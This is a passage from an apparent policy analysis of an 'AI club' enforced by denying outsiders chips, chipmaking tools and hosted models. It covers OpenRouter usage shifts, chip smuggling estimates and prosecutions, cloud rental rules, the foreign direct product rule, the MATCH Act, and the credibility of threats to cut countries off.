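According to Woodward and Rogoyski, this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to a running model. Until then, foreigners' remote use of American software had generally not counted as an export. Washington can therefore withhold hosted models more directly than it could by controlling weights. But the order was closer to a product recall than to conditional denial, because the cutoff also applied to American customers and no foreign government could end it by agreeing to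 anything.

Use of Chinese models rose sharply that month on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch among more than 400 models. In the last week of June, Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens (the small units of text in which AI companies measure usage), more than double the figure at the end of May and 78 percent more than American models, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. Their share kept rising after access returned. By mid-July, they accounted for a record 58 percent of the tokens that American companies used on the platform, Fortune (2026) reported.

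The suspension probably explains only a small part of this. Chinese models had already taken more than 30 percent of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter every week since February 8, compared with 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025. According to Quartz (2026), OpenRouter's analyst attributes the shift to price, since Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 percent less than the top American ones. In October the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that Chinese models had led American ones on the platform for 24 consecutive weeks (Chu, 2026, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*). That lead therefore began in late April, six weeks before the order. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, also released a strong and cheap new model, GLM-5.2, in mid-June.

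Token counts are a poor measure of spending, because a company can use a cheap model for huge volumes of simple work and still spend more on a few difficult tasks. Among American businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp, Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 percentage points in July to 43.5 percent. Ramp's lead economist found that growth in open models had not yet reduced spending on Anthropic or OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Customers came back after a 19-day cutoff of models that were only three days old, but they might not come back after a year, once they had rebuilt their software around something else.

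Governments may react more strongly than customers. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, although Washington never cut Europe off. The possibility of being cut off can therefore be enough to make even allies start building substitutes. These can take a long time to build, and Europe's Galileo did not offer its first services until 2016.

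### Do controls speed up Chinese progress?

China's push for self-sufficiency sped up after the United States restricted chips and chipmaking equipment in 2022. According to Fortune (2026), the June order may have vindicated that push. Neil Shah, an industry analyst, called the order "a great move for China". The economic argument is that Chinese companies that would rather buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gains revenue and learns from their complaints. They also have to adapt their own software, after which Nvidia's software would attract them less. On this view, denial raises d.

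The opposing view is that China would have made this progress anyway, and sooner. Its government made semiconductors a priority in the Made in China 2025 plan, seven years before the chip controls. Chinese companies also came to dominate solar panels and batteries without anyone denying them those goods. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, when TSMC could still make it on a 7-nanometre process. American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, so it had to rely on SMIC, which was still making Ascend chips on a roughly 7-nanometre process in 2025. With access to TSMC and ASML, Huawei would almost certainly have better chips today.

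Both arguments can be right because they concern different controls. Withholding finished chips gives Chinese manufacturers more customers, while withholding lithography machines and memory makes it harder for them to meet that demand. The second effect has probably been larger for advanced chips so far, given how far Huawei expects to trail Nvidia in 2028. Withholding chips but continuing to sell the machines would be the worst combination for a club, because it would increase demand for rival chips and help outsiders make them.

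The evidence is weaker for models. A shortage of chips may have pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient methods, but some of them may also have trained on banned chips or on the output of American models, a practice known as distillation. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the largest known attempt to distill its models. If distillation explains much of China's progress, access to hosted models helps outsiders build substitutes, and an effective cutoff could leave them further behind than the few months they lag now.

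### If Beijing withholds its models too

Outsiders can quickly replace American models because Chinese companies publish the weights of theirs. In August 2026, Beijing was considering limits on foreign access that could end this for the strongest Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that states that treat Chinese models as insurance against Washington would be exposed if Beijing changed its policy, for instance after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

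Outsiders would keep the weights they had already downloaded, because Beijing could not recall them. But those models would no longer improve unless someone else developed them further. An outsider four months behind the frontier on the day publication stopped could be sixteen months behind a year later. Its loss would then grow each year, and it would have to either reach an agreement with Washington or Beijing, perhaps by joining the World AI Cooperation Organization, or pay for its own frontier model.

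## How much reaches outsiders anyway?

Outsiders will get some of the inputs a club withholds. This leakage lowers the penalty, P, from the first day, whereas substitutes lower it over years. Tariffs have a similar problem called trade deflection, in which exporters avoid the duty by sending goods to other markets or through third countries.

### How goods get around a tariff

The simplest response to a tariff is to sell to someone else. Bown and Crowley (2007), in *Trade deflection and trade depression*, tracked Japanese exports of about 4,800 products to 37 countries from 1992 to 2001. During those years the United States put antidumping duties, extra tariffs on goods it considers unfairly cheap, on some of the products. After the United States imposed a duty of average size on a Japanese product, Japan's exports of it to the average third country rose by 5 to 7 percent.

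Suppose Japan had been selling $100 million of a product to the United States and $200 million elsewhere, and the duty halved its American sales. A 6 percent rise elsewhere would replace $12 million of the lost $50 million, or about a quarter, probably at lower prices.

Bown and Crowley also found that when the United States taxed a product from a country other than Japan, Japanese exports of that product to that country fell by 5 to 19 percent, presumably because local manufacturers sold more at home. Members of a club could similarly lose sales in an outsider's home market.

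Nordhaus took his parameters from a trade model that lets exporters redirect their sales, so his estimates of P probably already allow for some deflection. Deflection also becomes harder as the club grows, because each new member leaves one fewer untaxed market.

Trade through a third country is closer to a true leak. After the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, it imported much more from Vietnam, which bought more from China. Some Chinese goods passed through Vietnam almost unchanged, but manufacturers also moved factories there and kept buying Chinese parts. Trade statistics do not easily separate the two, although China loses the assembly work only when a factory moves.

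Goods under an export ban can still reach the target through third countries. After Western governments restricted sales to Russia in 2022, Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply, and so did those countries' exports to Russia. All three belong to a customs union with Russia, which makes it easy to send goods on.

How much reaches outsiders depends heavily on the profit from evasion. Avoiding a 4 percent tariff on $100,000 of goods saves $4,000, which extra shipping and the risk of a fine can easily outweigh. Smuggled AI chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). On $100,000 of chips, that leaves $50,000 to $100,000 to cover costs and pay everyone involved.

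### Estimates of chip smuggling

Estimates of how many chips smugglers bring into China have risen quickly. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) guessed that the total for that year would be in the hundreds, or perhaps the low thousands. For 2024, CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases and estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up 6 percent of the capacity for running models that China acquired that year, and 10 percent of its new capacity for training them.

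Epoch's estimate is higher and covers two years. The median is 660,000 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing speed) by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI compute in China, and the 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025, but the number of smuggled chips rose by only two-thirds, because smugglers had switched to faster chips.

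Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways and combined them:

- The diversion estimate starts with the chips that indictments and news reports say left the legal supply chain, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounts these for false or exaggerated claims, scales them up for cases that nobody noticed, and gets a median of about 530,000.
- The resale estimate starts with China's grey market. Epoch multiplies the number of sellers, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be anything from about 200 to 12,000. After an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers, the median is about 700,000.

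The detection rate is the weakest number in the diversion estimate. Epoch assumes that authorities and journalists have noticed about a quarter of the smuggling but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. It chose these figures partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate also relies on few known cases. Servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and chips imported by Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total, and no prosecutor has announced charges against Megaspeed.

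Other estimates are similar, but they share some of the same assumptions. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. He started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch's resale estimate also draws on CNAS.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a way to look for smuggling beyond the known cases, by comparing countries' trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion difference, though two countries' records of the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons.

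The leakage rate depends on how many chips China would have bought without controls. Epoch's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that China had bought legally or made about 1.2 million. If China would otherwise have had a sixth of that total, in line with its share of world output, the controls denied it about 2.5 million. Smuggling would then have replaced a little over a quarter of the denied chips, or between 12 and 65 percent across Epoch's range. This is a rough guide, since China might have bought far more or less than its share of output suggests.

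### What prosecutors have proved

American courts have confirmed only a small part of these totals. In November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) said it had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars.

The value of smuggled chips that prosecutors announce can be a poor measure of how much reaches China. In October 2025, a Houston-area businessman and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in what the local US attorney called the first conviction for diverting AI chips (KEDT, *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China*, 2025). They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about eight months (EIN Presswire, *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*). Much of that never arrived. Epoch, citing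 the plea deal, reports that 1,776 chips reached China, which would have cost about $55 million at 2025 prices.

In the largest case, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) alleges that a Southeast Asian intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. One of the three men charged, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The charges against the company's co-founder and a former sales manager remain unproven. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself.

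The Department of Justice announced another indictment on October 1, also over servers allegedly sent to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). Singapore has a case against five people and six companies. It involves 917 servers that may contain restricted Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

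Prosecutors say the Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, almost two and a half years before the indictment. Epoch notes that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. But for a club, a late discovery does little to restore P, because the outsider keeps using the chips until they wear out.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia. Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that Megaspeed emerged in 2023 from an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to press reporting that Epoch cites. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips.

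Some or all of the other 50,000 chips are suspected of having gone to China. A gap in an inventory does not show where the chips are, and Epoch's model allows for any number from zero to 50,000 having gone there. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. After months of inquiry, Malaysia has not established that any of the hardware left the country. In November 2026, Megaspeed hired an American law firm to count its chips.

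The US government has confirmed that it is investigating Megaspeed, but not that the diversion took place. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, which continues. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that neither department has disclosed any charges.

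The case became much better known in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head. Investigators had reached no conclusion on claims that she worked for Chinese intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

Megaspeed's largest customer is the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to a Financial Times report cited by UA.News. If the missing chips are in China, they were smuggled there. If they are still in Malaysia, Chinese companies may be renting them, which was generally legal but reduces the penalty on China almost as much.

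### Renting chips abroad

American rules long restricted Chinese companies more when they bought chips than when they rented them. Their purchases abroad have required a licence since November 2023, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But they could generally rent the same chips in a foreign data centre unless they were on a sanctions list or used them for a prohibited purpose. A senator's letter cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models in this way, according to MeriTalk.

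Rented compute may be about as important to China as smuggled chips. The Institute for Progress forecast that it would supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026, which would make it equal to a third of the compute inside the country. At the end of 2025, a third of the compute inside China was about 620,000 H100-equivalents, slightly below Epoch's median estimate for smuggled compute. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents were available to rent worldwide at that time, so renting 620,000 would have taken up only about 7 percent of the market.

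These figures are uncertain because providers have not had to report who uses their chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses this compute without requiring some form of customer check.

A club has more control over rented compute than over smuggled chips. The hardware stays in one place and the provider bills regularly, so inspectors have many chances to find a prohibited customer and have its access cut off.

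### The rule of November 16, 2026

The US Commerce Department's new rule, which was due to take effect on November 19, restricts this route. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The rule applies worldwide, and the TPP of linked data centres is added together, according to National Law Review (2026).

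TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs almost 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, which cost roughly $23 million in 2025.

Even 750 H100s could do useful work. Running at 40 percent of their top speed for 16-bit operations, they could perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1 in about five months. They could not train a much larger model quickly or serve hundreds of millions of users.

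The rule also gives data centres new duties:

- Suppliers must find out how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns them, and keep records. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows it needs a licence, according to Legal 500.
- A data centre that was already serving Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days to get a licence, which means until mid-February 2027 if the rule took effect on schedule. The rule doesn't explain what happens if the Commerce Department has not decided by then.

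The rule's separate licence requirement for countries with a high risk of diversion covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they or their suppliers meet monthly reporting requirements.

How much the rule reduces leakage will depend on the department, which will decide applications case by case and could license a great deal of rental to Chinese customers. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. Asian data centres are looking for American customers, which suggests that they, at least, expect to lose business.

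### How models leak

An outsider can also gain some of a hosted model's abilities by training its own model on the hosted model's answers, which is called distillation. It is hard to say how much this contributes to Chinese models, because their developers also do a lot of original research.

Copied models reach more outsiders than smuggled chips do. A smuggled chip can be used in only one data centre at a time, but when a developer publishes the weights of a distilled model, every outsider can get a copy. This reduces the penalty most for outsiders that can also get chips or cloud access.

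### What a leak does to the penalty

The earlier formula put the loss of output at 1 − k^A, where A is compute's share in output and k is the fraction of its compute that a country keeps. If a share ℓ of the denied compute gets through, the country has k + ℓ(1 − k) in total, and its output falls by

1 − (k + ℓ(1 − k))^A

The table uses k = 0.2 and A = 5 percent. The net loss subtracts the money the country does not spend on the compute it still lacks.

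| Share of denied compute that leaks | Compute the country has | Output lost | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 percent | 7.7 percent | 3.7 percent |
| A quarter | 40 percent | 4.5 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Half | 60 percent | 2.5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Three-quarters | 80 percent | 1.1 percent | 0.1 percent |

Early leaks matter most because the outsider uses them for its most valuable work. Enforcement therefore has the most effect when fairly little is leaking already. Reducing leakage from a quarter to zero adds 3.2 points to the loss of output, while reducing it from three-quarters to half adds only 1.4.

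The net loss in the table assumes that leaked compute costs the normal price. If the country pays 1.5 to 2 times as much, a leak of a quarter leaves a net loss of 2.0 to 2.5 percent instead of 1.5 percent. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since part of the markup goes to resellers inside the country.

Leaks weaken the penalty even more when compute is hard to replace. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, full denial lowers the same country's output by 16.7 percent, but by only 7.0 percent if a quarter of the compute leaks through. With an elasticity of 2, the same leak reduces the loss only from 5.5 to 3.6 percent.

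The rough figures above suggest that smuggling raised China's compute from about a third to about half of what it would have had without the restrictions. If A is 1 percent, this reduces China's lost output from 1.1 to 0.7 percent, before counting what it paid for the chips. Smaller outsiders could make up more of their shortfall with far fewer smuggled chips. The 1,776 chips in the Houston case were a tiny fraction of China's compute, but they would give a country that wanted 10,000 chips more than a sixth of them.

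Leaks weaken a tariff less than they weaken a cutoff of compute. If a quarter of an outsider's exports escape the duty, its loss falls by roughly a quarter, from $15.6 billion to $11.7 billion in Nordhaus's American example. If a quarter of the compute leaks, the net loss in the table falls by 60 percent at normal prices, and by a third to almost a half at smugglers' prices.

Denial probably also leaks more than a small tariff, because evading it is much more profitable and the club usually doesn't control the final border. Goods evading a tariff have to get past the club's own customs officers, whereas smuggled chips only have to enter a country that wants them, such as China, where selling them is legal. A high tariff would also attract smugglers, but Nordhaus's club needs a tariff of only a few percent.

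The difference can decide whether a state joins. Suppose a tariff and a denial would each cost an outsider 3.7 percent of its output, and membership would cost it 2.6 percent. With no leaks, either penalty is enough to make it join. If a quarter leaks, the tariff still costs it 2.8 percent, so it joins, but the denial costs it at most 2.5 percent, so it stays out.

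## How can one state bind the other suppliers?

An outsider can avoid the penalty by buying lawfully from a country that never agreed to withhold anything. No state makes every part of an advanced AI chip at home, so a club led by the United States needs other governments to refuse the same customers. Since 2020 Washington has relied heavily on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

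### Why one missing supplier matters so much

A tariff harms an outsider roughly in proportion to the share of the outsider's exports it covers. If the countries that buy half of those exports levy the tariff, the outsider suffers about half as much harm as it would if every buyer did, or somewhat less if it can sell more elsewhere.

A single holdout can make denial fail. Suppose an outsider buys equally good chips from five companies, and four of them stop selling. If the fifth can expand its production, the outsider gets all the chips it wants and the penalty, P, is close to zero. Even a holdout that replaces only half of the missing compute removes most of the penalty, just as smuggling on that scale would. The incentive to keep selling also grows as competitors leave, because the holdout can charge more.

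Making a chip takes many steps, and an outsider needs all of them. A club can therefore withhold chips without the help of most of the industry if it controls every supplier of one step that outsiders cannot do themselves.

| Step | Main suppliers | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | United States |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
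| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
| Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, an older method | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Netherlands, Japan |
| Machines for etching, coating and inspecting silicon | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |

A club that wants to deny an outsider finished chips needs Taiwan above all. It also needs the Netherlands, Japan and the United States if it wants to stop the outsider from making its own. No American company makes complete lithography machines for advanced chips, but every step of production uses American technology. TSMC's factories use American etching machines, for example, and some of the lasers in ASML's DUV machines come from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns.

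### How the foreign direct product rule works

The foreign direct product rule can apply to goods that have never been in the United States. It has about a dozen versions, set out in the regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and each works in three steps:

1. The product must have a link to the United States. Faegre Drinker (2024), a law firm, explains that a foreign product qualifies if it comes directly from certain US technology or software. It also qualifies if a factory made it using major equipment that itself came directly from such technology.
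2. The destination or the buyer must match. Some versions cover goods going to particular countries, and others cover any sale that involves particular companies.
3. The sale must need a licence. Many goods that fall under US rules do not, as Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) guidance explains, because this depends on the type of product, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

Suppose a company in Singapore designs a powerful AI chip without American help and has TSMC make it in Taiwan. TSMC uses American machines, which link the chip to the United States. The rule's advanced computing version covers such chips wherever they go, so the chip also meets the destination condition. If a Taiwanese company then builds the chip into a server, US rules still apply, according to National Law Review.

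Whether the sale needs a licence depends first on the customer. A German company could normally buy the chip without one, but a Chinese company's German subsidiary could not. For some destinations every buyer needs a licence, and the chances of getting one vary. Legal 500 notes that BIS presumes it will approve such sales to the United Arab Emirates.

Since November 2026, licensing has also depended on who designed the chip. Under earlier rules for manufacturers and packaging companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), BIS already presumed that an advanced processor was a data centre chip unless the manufacturer could show otherwise. The November rule makes this harder to show when the designer is based in, or owned from, China, Singapore or certain other countries. TSMC also needs a licence to deliver a data centre chip to any destination if BIS has neither approved nor authorised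 the designer. In the example, TSMC might therefore need a licence even for the German customer. The change makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through a front company, which is reportedly how Huawei got some of its stockpile of TSMC processors.

A manufacturer in Taiwan obeys because it depends on its American suppliers. BIS can fine a company that breaks the rule and cut it off from American technology, and TSMC could not run its factories for long without American parts and software.

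### From Huawei's chips to allied machines

Older versions of the foreign direct product rule covered items such as military equipment and satellites. In 2020 the United States wrote a version for a single company, Huawei, as Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* describes. BIS expanded it that August to cover almost any chip made with American equipment if Huawei was the buyer, a middleman or the end user. Under the rule, TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, even though Taiwan's government had not agreed to any such ban.

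In October 2022, BIS added versions of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and supercomputers, aimed at China as a whole. These kept foreign factories from supplying China with the most powerful AI chips. They did not cover most foreign chipmaking machines, so ASML and Tokyo Electron could still supply China's most advanced factories when American toolmakers no longer could.

Washington first tried to close this gap by negotiation. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Netherlands blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. In January 2023, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an unpublished agreement. That July, Japan began requiring licences to export 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. In September, the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, which print finer circuits by shining light through a layer of water.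 Neither government named China as the target.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the Dutch and Japanese governments still let ASML and Tokyo Electron service equipment in Chinese factories, including models they can no longer sell there, while American companies may not. Sales of less advanced DUV machines also continued. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that Huawei's Ascend chips depend on this equipment.

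A dispute over two older models of ASML's chipmaking machines shows how American jurisdiction can change an ally's policy. In October 2023, the United States began requiring licences to send these machines to advanced Chinese factories, on the grounds that they contained American parts. In September 2024, the Netherlands added the machines to its own licence requirements, which had left them out a year earlier. ASML could then apply to The Hague instead of Washington, which gave the Dutch government back control of the decision. This is good evidence that the pressure can work, though the Dutch may approve sales that Washington would refuse.

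### Exemptions for states with their own controls

In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its foreign direct product rule to foreign chipmaking machines. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that Chinese companies had kept buying foreign machines that were made with American technology or contained chips made with it. One new version of the rule covers certain advanced machines going to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Another covers a wider range of machines for listed companies that help China make advanced chips.

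A machine now has a link to the United States if it contains even one chip made with American equipment. BIS considers this equipment so common in chip factories that it presumes every chip was made with it. Almost any modern machine of a listed type therefore has this link.

BIS then exempted most exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. It reasoned that their governments belonged to international export control groups and had the legal power to restrict the machines on their own. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore were not among the 33, but under the version of the rule for advanced machines, a country outside the list can get an exemption by adopting equivalent controls.

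The exemptions gave South Korea more reason to match American policy than they gave the Netherlands or Japan. Those two countries were exempt because they could control their exports, whether or not they controlled everything Washington wanted, and their companies could go on servicing machines in China.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would make the exemption depend on what allies actually do. The House draft of US Congress' *MATCH Act* (2026) would work as follows:

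- Allies that make chipmaking equipment would have 150 days to adopt controls with the same practical effect as the American ones. They would have to stop selling listed machines to China and refuse to service equipment in its advanced factories.
- US officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if allies were already taking concrete steps.
- If an ally still fell short, the United States would have to apply its own controls to that country's machines.
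- It could lift those controls once the ally adopted matching ones, but would have to reimpose them if the ally later weakened its policy.

The draft would expire after five years. It also exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, which protects the South Korean memory makers.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on April 22, according to TrendForce. In November its supporters tried to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Dutch foreign minister said during a visit to Beijing that his government was focused on stopping the MATCH Act (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). A day later, the trade minister told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). In early December the Dutch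 parliament wrote to Congress to object, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten was seeking support from other European governments, according to *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the act.

### What allied suppliers could lose

China accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20 percent in 2026. IO+ estimates that the MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion in annual sales at risk. That equals roughly 0.7 percent of Dutch output, though ASML spends much of the money on parts made abroad.

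Estimates of how much a servicing ban alone would hurt ASML vary widely. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 percent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). But the usual figure for ASML's service revenue in China is $1 billion to $1.5 billion, about 3 to 4 percent of its total revenue. Dassen's estimate probably also includes lost machine sales.

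China could also retaliate against the supplier's country. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* gives the example of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company in the Netherlands. The Dutch government took control of it in 2025, partly because of American pressure. China's response disrupted supplies so badly that Honda had to stop production in Mexico. In 2026 China also adopted rules threatening foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. ASML might then be unable to obey both American and Chinese law.

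Allies also notice when Washington makes exceptions for its own companies. It has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that such changes make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. A government that gives up sales for a common policy will want some assurance that the policy will last.

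### Can an exemption make matching worthwhile?

The case for the MATCH Act's approach is that it reduces what an ally gains by holding out. Suppose selling to an outsider earns an ally's companies $3 billion a year. Without a foreign direct product rule, the ally gives up $3 billion by joining the denial and nothing by staying out. If the United States can use the rule to block the sales anyway, the ally loses the $3 billion either way. Adopting its own controls then costs it almost nothing more and lets its own officials decide who gets a licence.

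The ally must believe that the United States would block the sales. If it sees only a one-in-three chance of that, holding out is still worth $2 billion a year on average, before counting any fines. It has some reason to doubt the threat, because the ultimate penalty for ASML would be losing access to American technology, and American chip factories need ASML's machines. European governments also defied a similar American claim in 1982, when they told companies to keep working on a Soviet gas pipeline.

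ChinaTalk argues that a repeat is less likely. The United States has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan for years, and both have tacitly accepted the foreign direct product rule as a way to stop smugglers in other countries. The bill also threatens the income of particular companies, whereas European leaders saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security. These distinctions are reasonable, but the Dutch reaction in November suggests that ChinaTalk underestimated how much the bill would matter to The Hague.

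Even if the pressure works, the ally is $3 billion a year worse off than before the rule, so its government may enforce the rule as weakly as it can. It could copy the American list but grant licences generously, or assign few inspectors. Washington might not notice, since CSIS reports that BIS has lost many of its experienced negotiators and cut back its staff's contact with foreign governments.

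CSIS also claims that neither the Netherlands nor Japan can control goods that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-member export control group, does not cover. This seems too strong, because both countries went beyond the Wassenaar list in 2023. But they would need time to change their laws, and 150 days may not be enough. Chinese factories could use the delay to stockpile. Two Chinese memory makers already have enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+.

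Servicing is the one thing that Chinese chipmakers cannot easily stockpile. IO+ reports that output from China's factories would start to deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, and some experts expect the machines to stop working within a year. ChinaTalk is more sceptical, because most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese and could keep doing so for another employer. Replacing specialised parts would be harder, especially for lithography machines. Servicing, like cloud access, is useful to an AI club because a supplier can stop and restart it.

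Suppliers could also escape the foreign direct product rule by removing American technology from their products. This would take ASML a long time, because it would have to replace Cymer's lasers and also get every chip in the machine from a factory with no American equipment. The House draft of the MATCH Act also closes the usual loophole for small amounts of American content. The breadth of the rule makes evasion impractical in the short run, but over time it gives every foreign manufacturer a reason to avoid American tools in new designs, and each one that succeeds weakens Washington's leverage over the others.

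### Could a supplier veto a club, or lead one?

A state that controls a bottleneck can keep selling its own product to outsiders, unless the United States overrides it, but it usually cannot undo the whole penalty. If the Netherlands sold EUV machines to an outsider, the buyer would still need etching machines, high-bandwidth memory and years of practice before it could make advanced AI chips. Taiwan could do more damage by refusing to take part, because it can supply finished processors. But Taiwan is poorly placed to defy the United States, because TSMC depends on foreign machines and Taiwan depends on American military support.

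To lead a club, a supplier would have to set conditions that even the United States had to respect. In principle, the Netherlands could write its own direct product rule, letting ASML sell and service EUV machines only for factories that agreed not to supply states outside an AI agreement. This would affect TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and through them almost every buyer of advanced chips, including American ones. Some critics quoted by IO+ complain that the Dutch have given in to pressure from Washington for years, although ASML is Europe's strongest source of geopolitical leverage.

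The Netherlands would be unlikely to try this alone, because ASML needs American parts that Washington could withhold in response. CSIS adds that the European Union has no equivalent of BIS to enforce such a rule, and that European governments already fear American tariffs or the loss of weapons and intelligence if they resist US export controls.

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have more influence if they acted together, since the United States cannot replace all four. They could offer to cooperate in return for compensation and a say in which outsiders may buy. They might also prefer an AI club to the present controls on China. Under conditional denial, ASML would get its Chinese customers back if China joined, while the MATCH Act contains no terms that would let China buy the machines again.

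## Would the club carry out the threat, and keep its promise to members?

A government deciding whether to join an AI club has to judge whether the club would cut it off for staying out and supply it if it joined. Members of Nordhaus's climate club have little reason to back out of their threat, because they collect money from the tariffs they impose on non-members, whereas an AI club would make no money by withholding chips.

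Let L be what a state would lose each year without AI inputs, p the chance that the club cuts it off if it stays out, and q the chance that the club supplies it if it joins. Staying out then costs the state pL on average. Joining costs it C, the net cost of the obligations, plus (1 − q)L. Leaving aside G, the state joins when

(p + q − 1)L ≥ C

Suppose L is $100 billion and C is $40 billion. If the state puts both chances at 80 percent, the effective penalty is $60 billion and it joins. If it puts both at 65 percent, the penalty is $30 billion and it stays out. Doubt about the promise lowers the penalty as much as equal doubt about the threat. With a certain cutoff and no chance of supply (p = 1, q = 0), the penalty is zero, as in the embargo described earlier.

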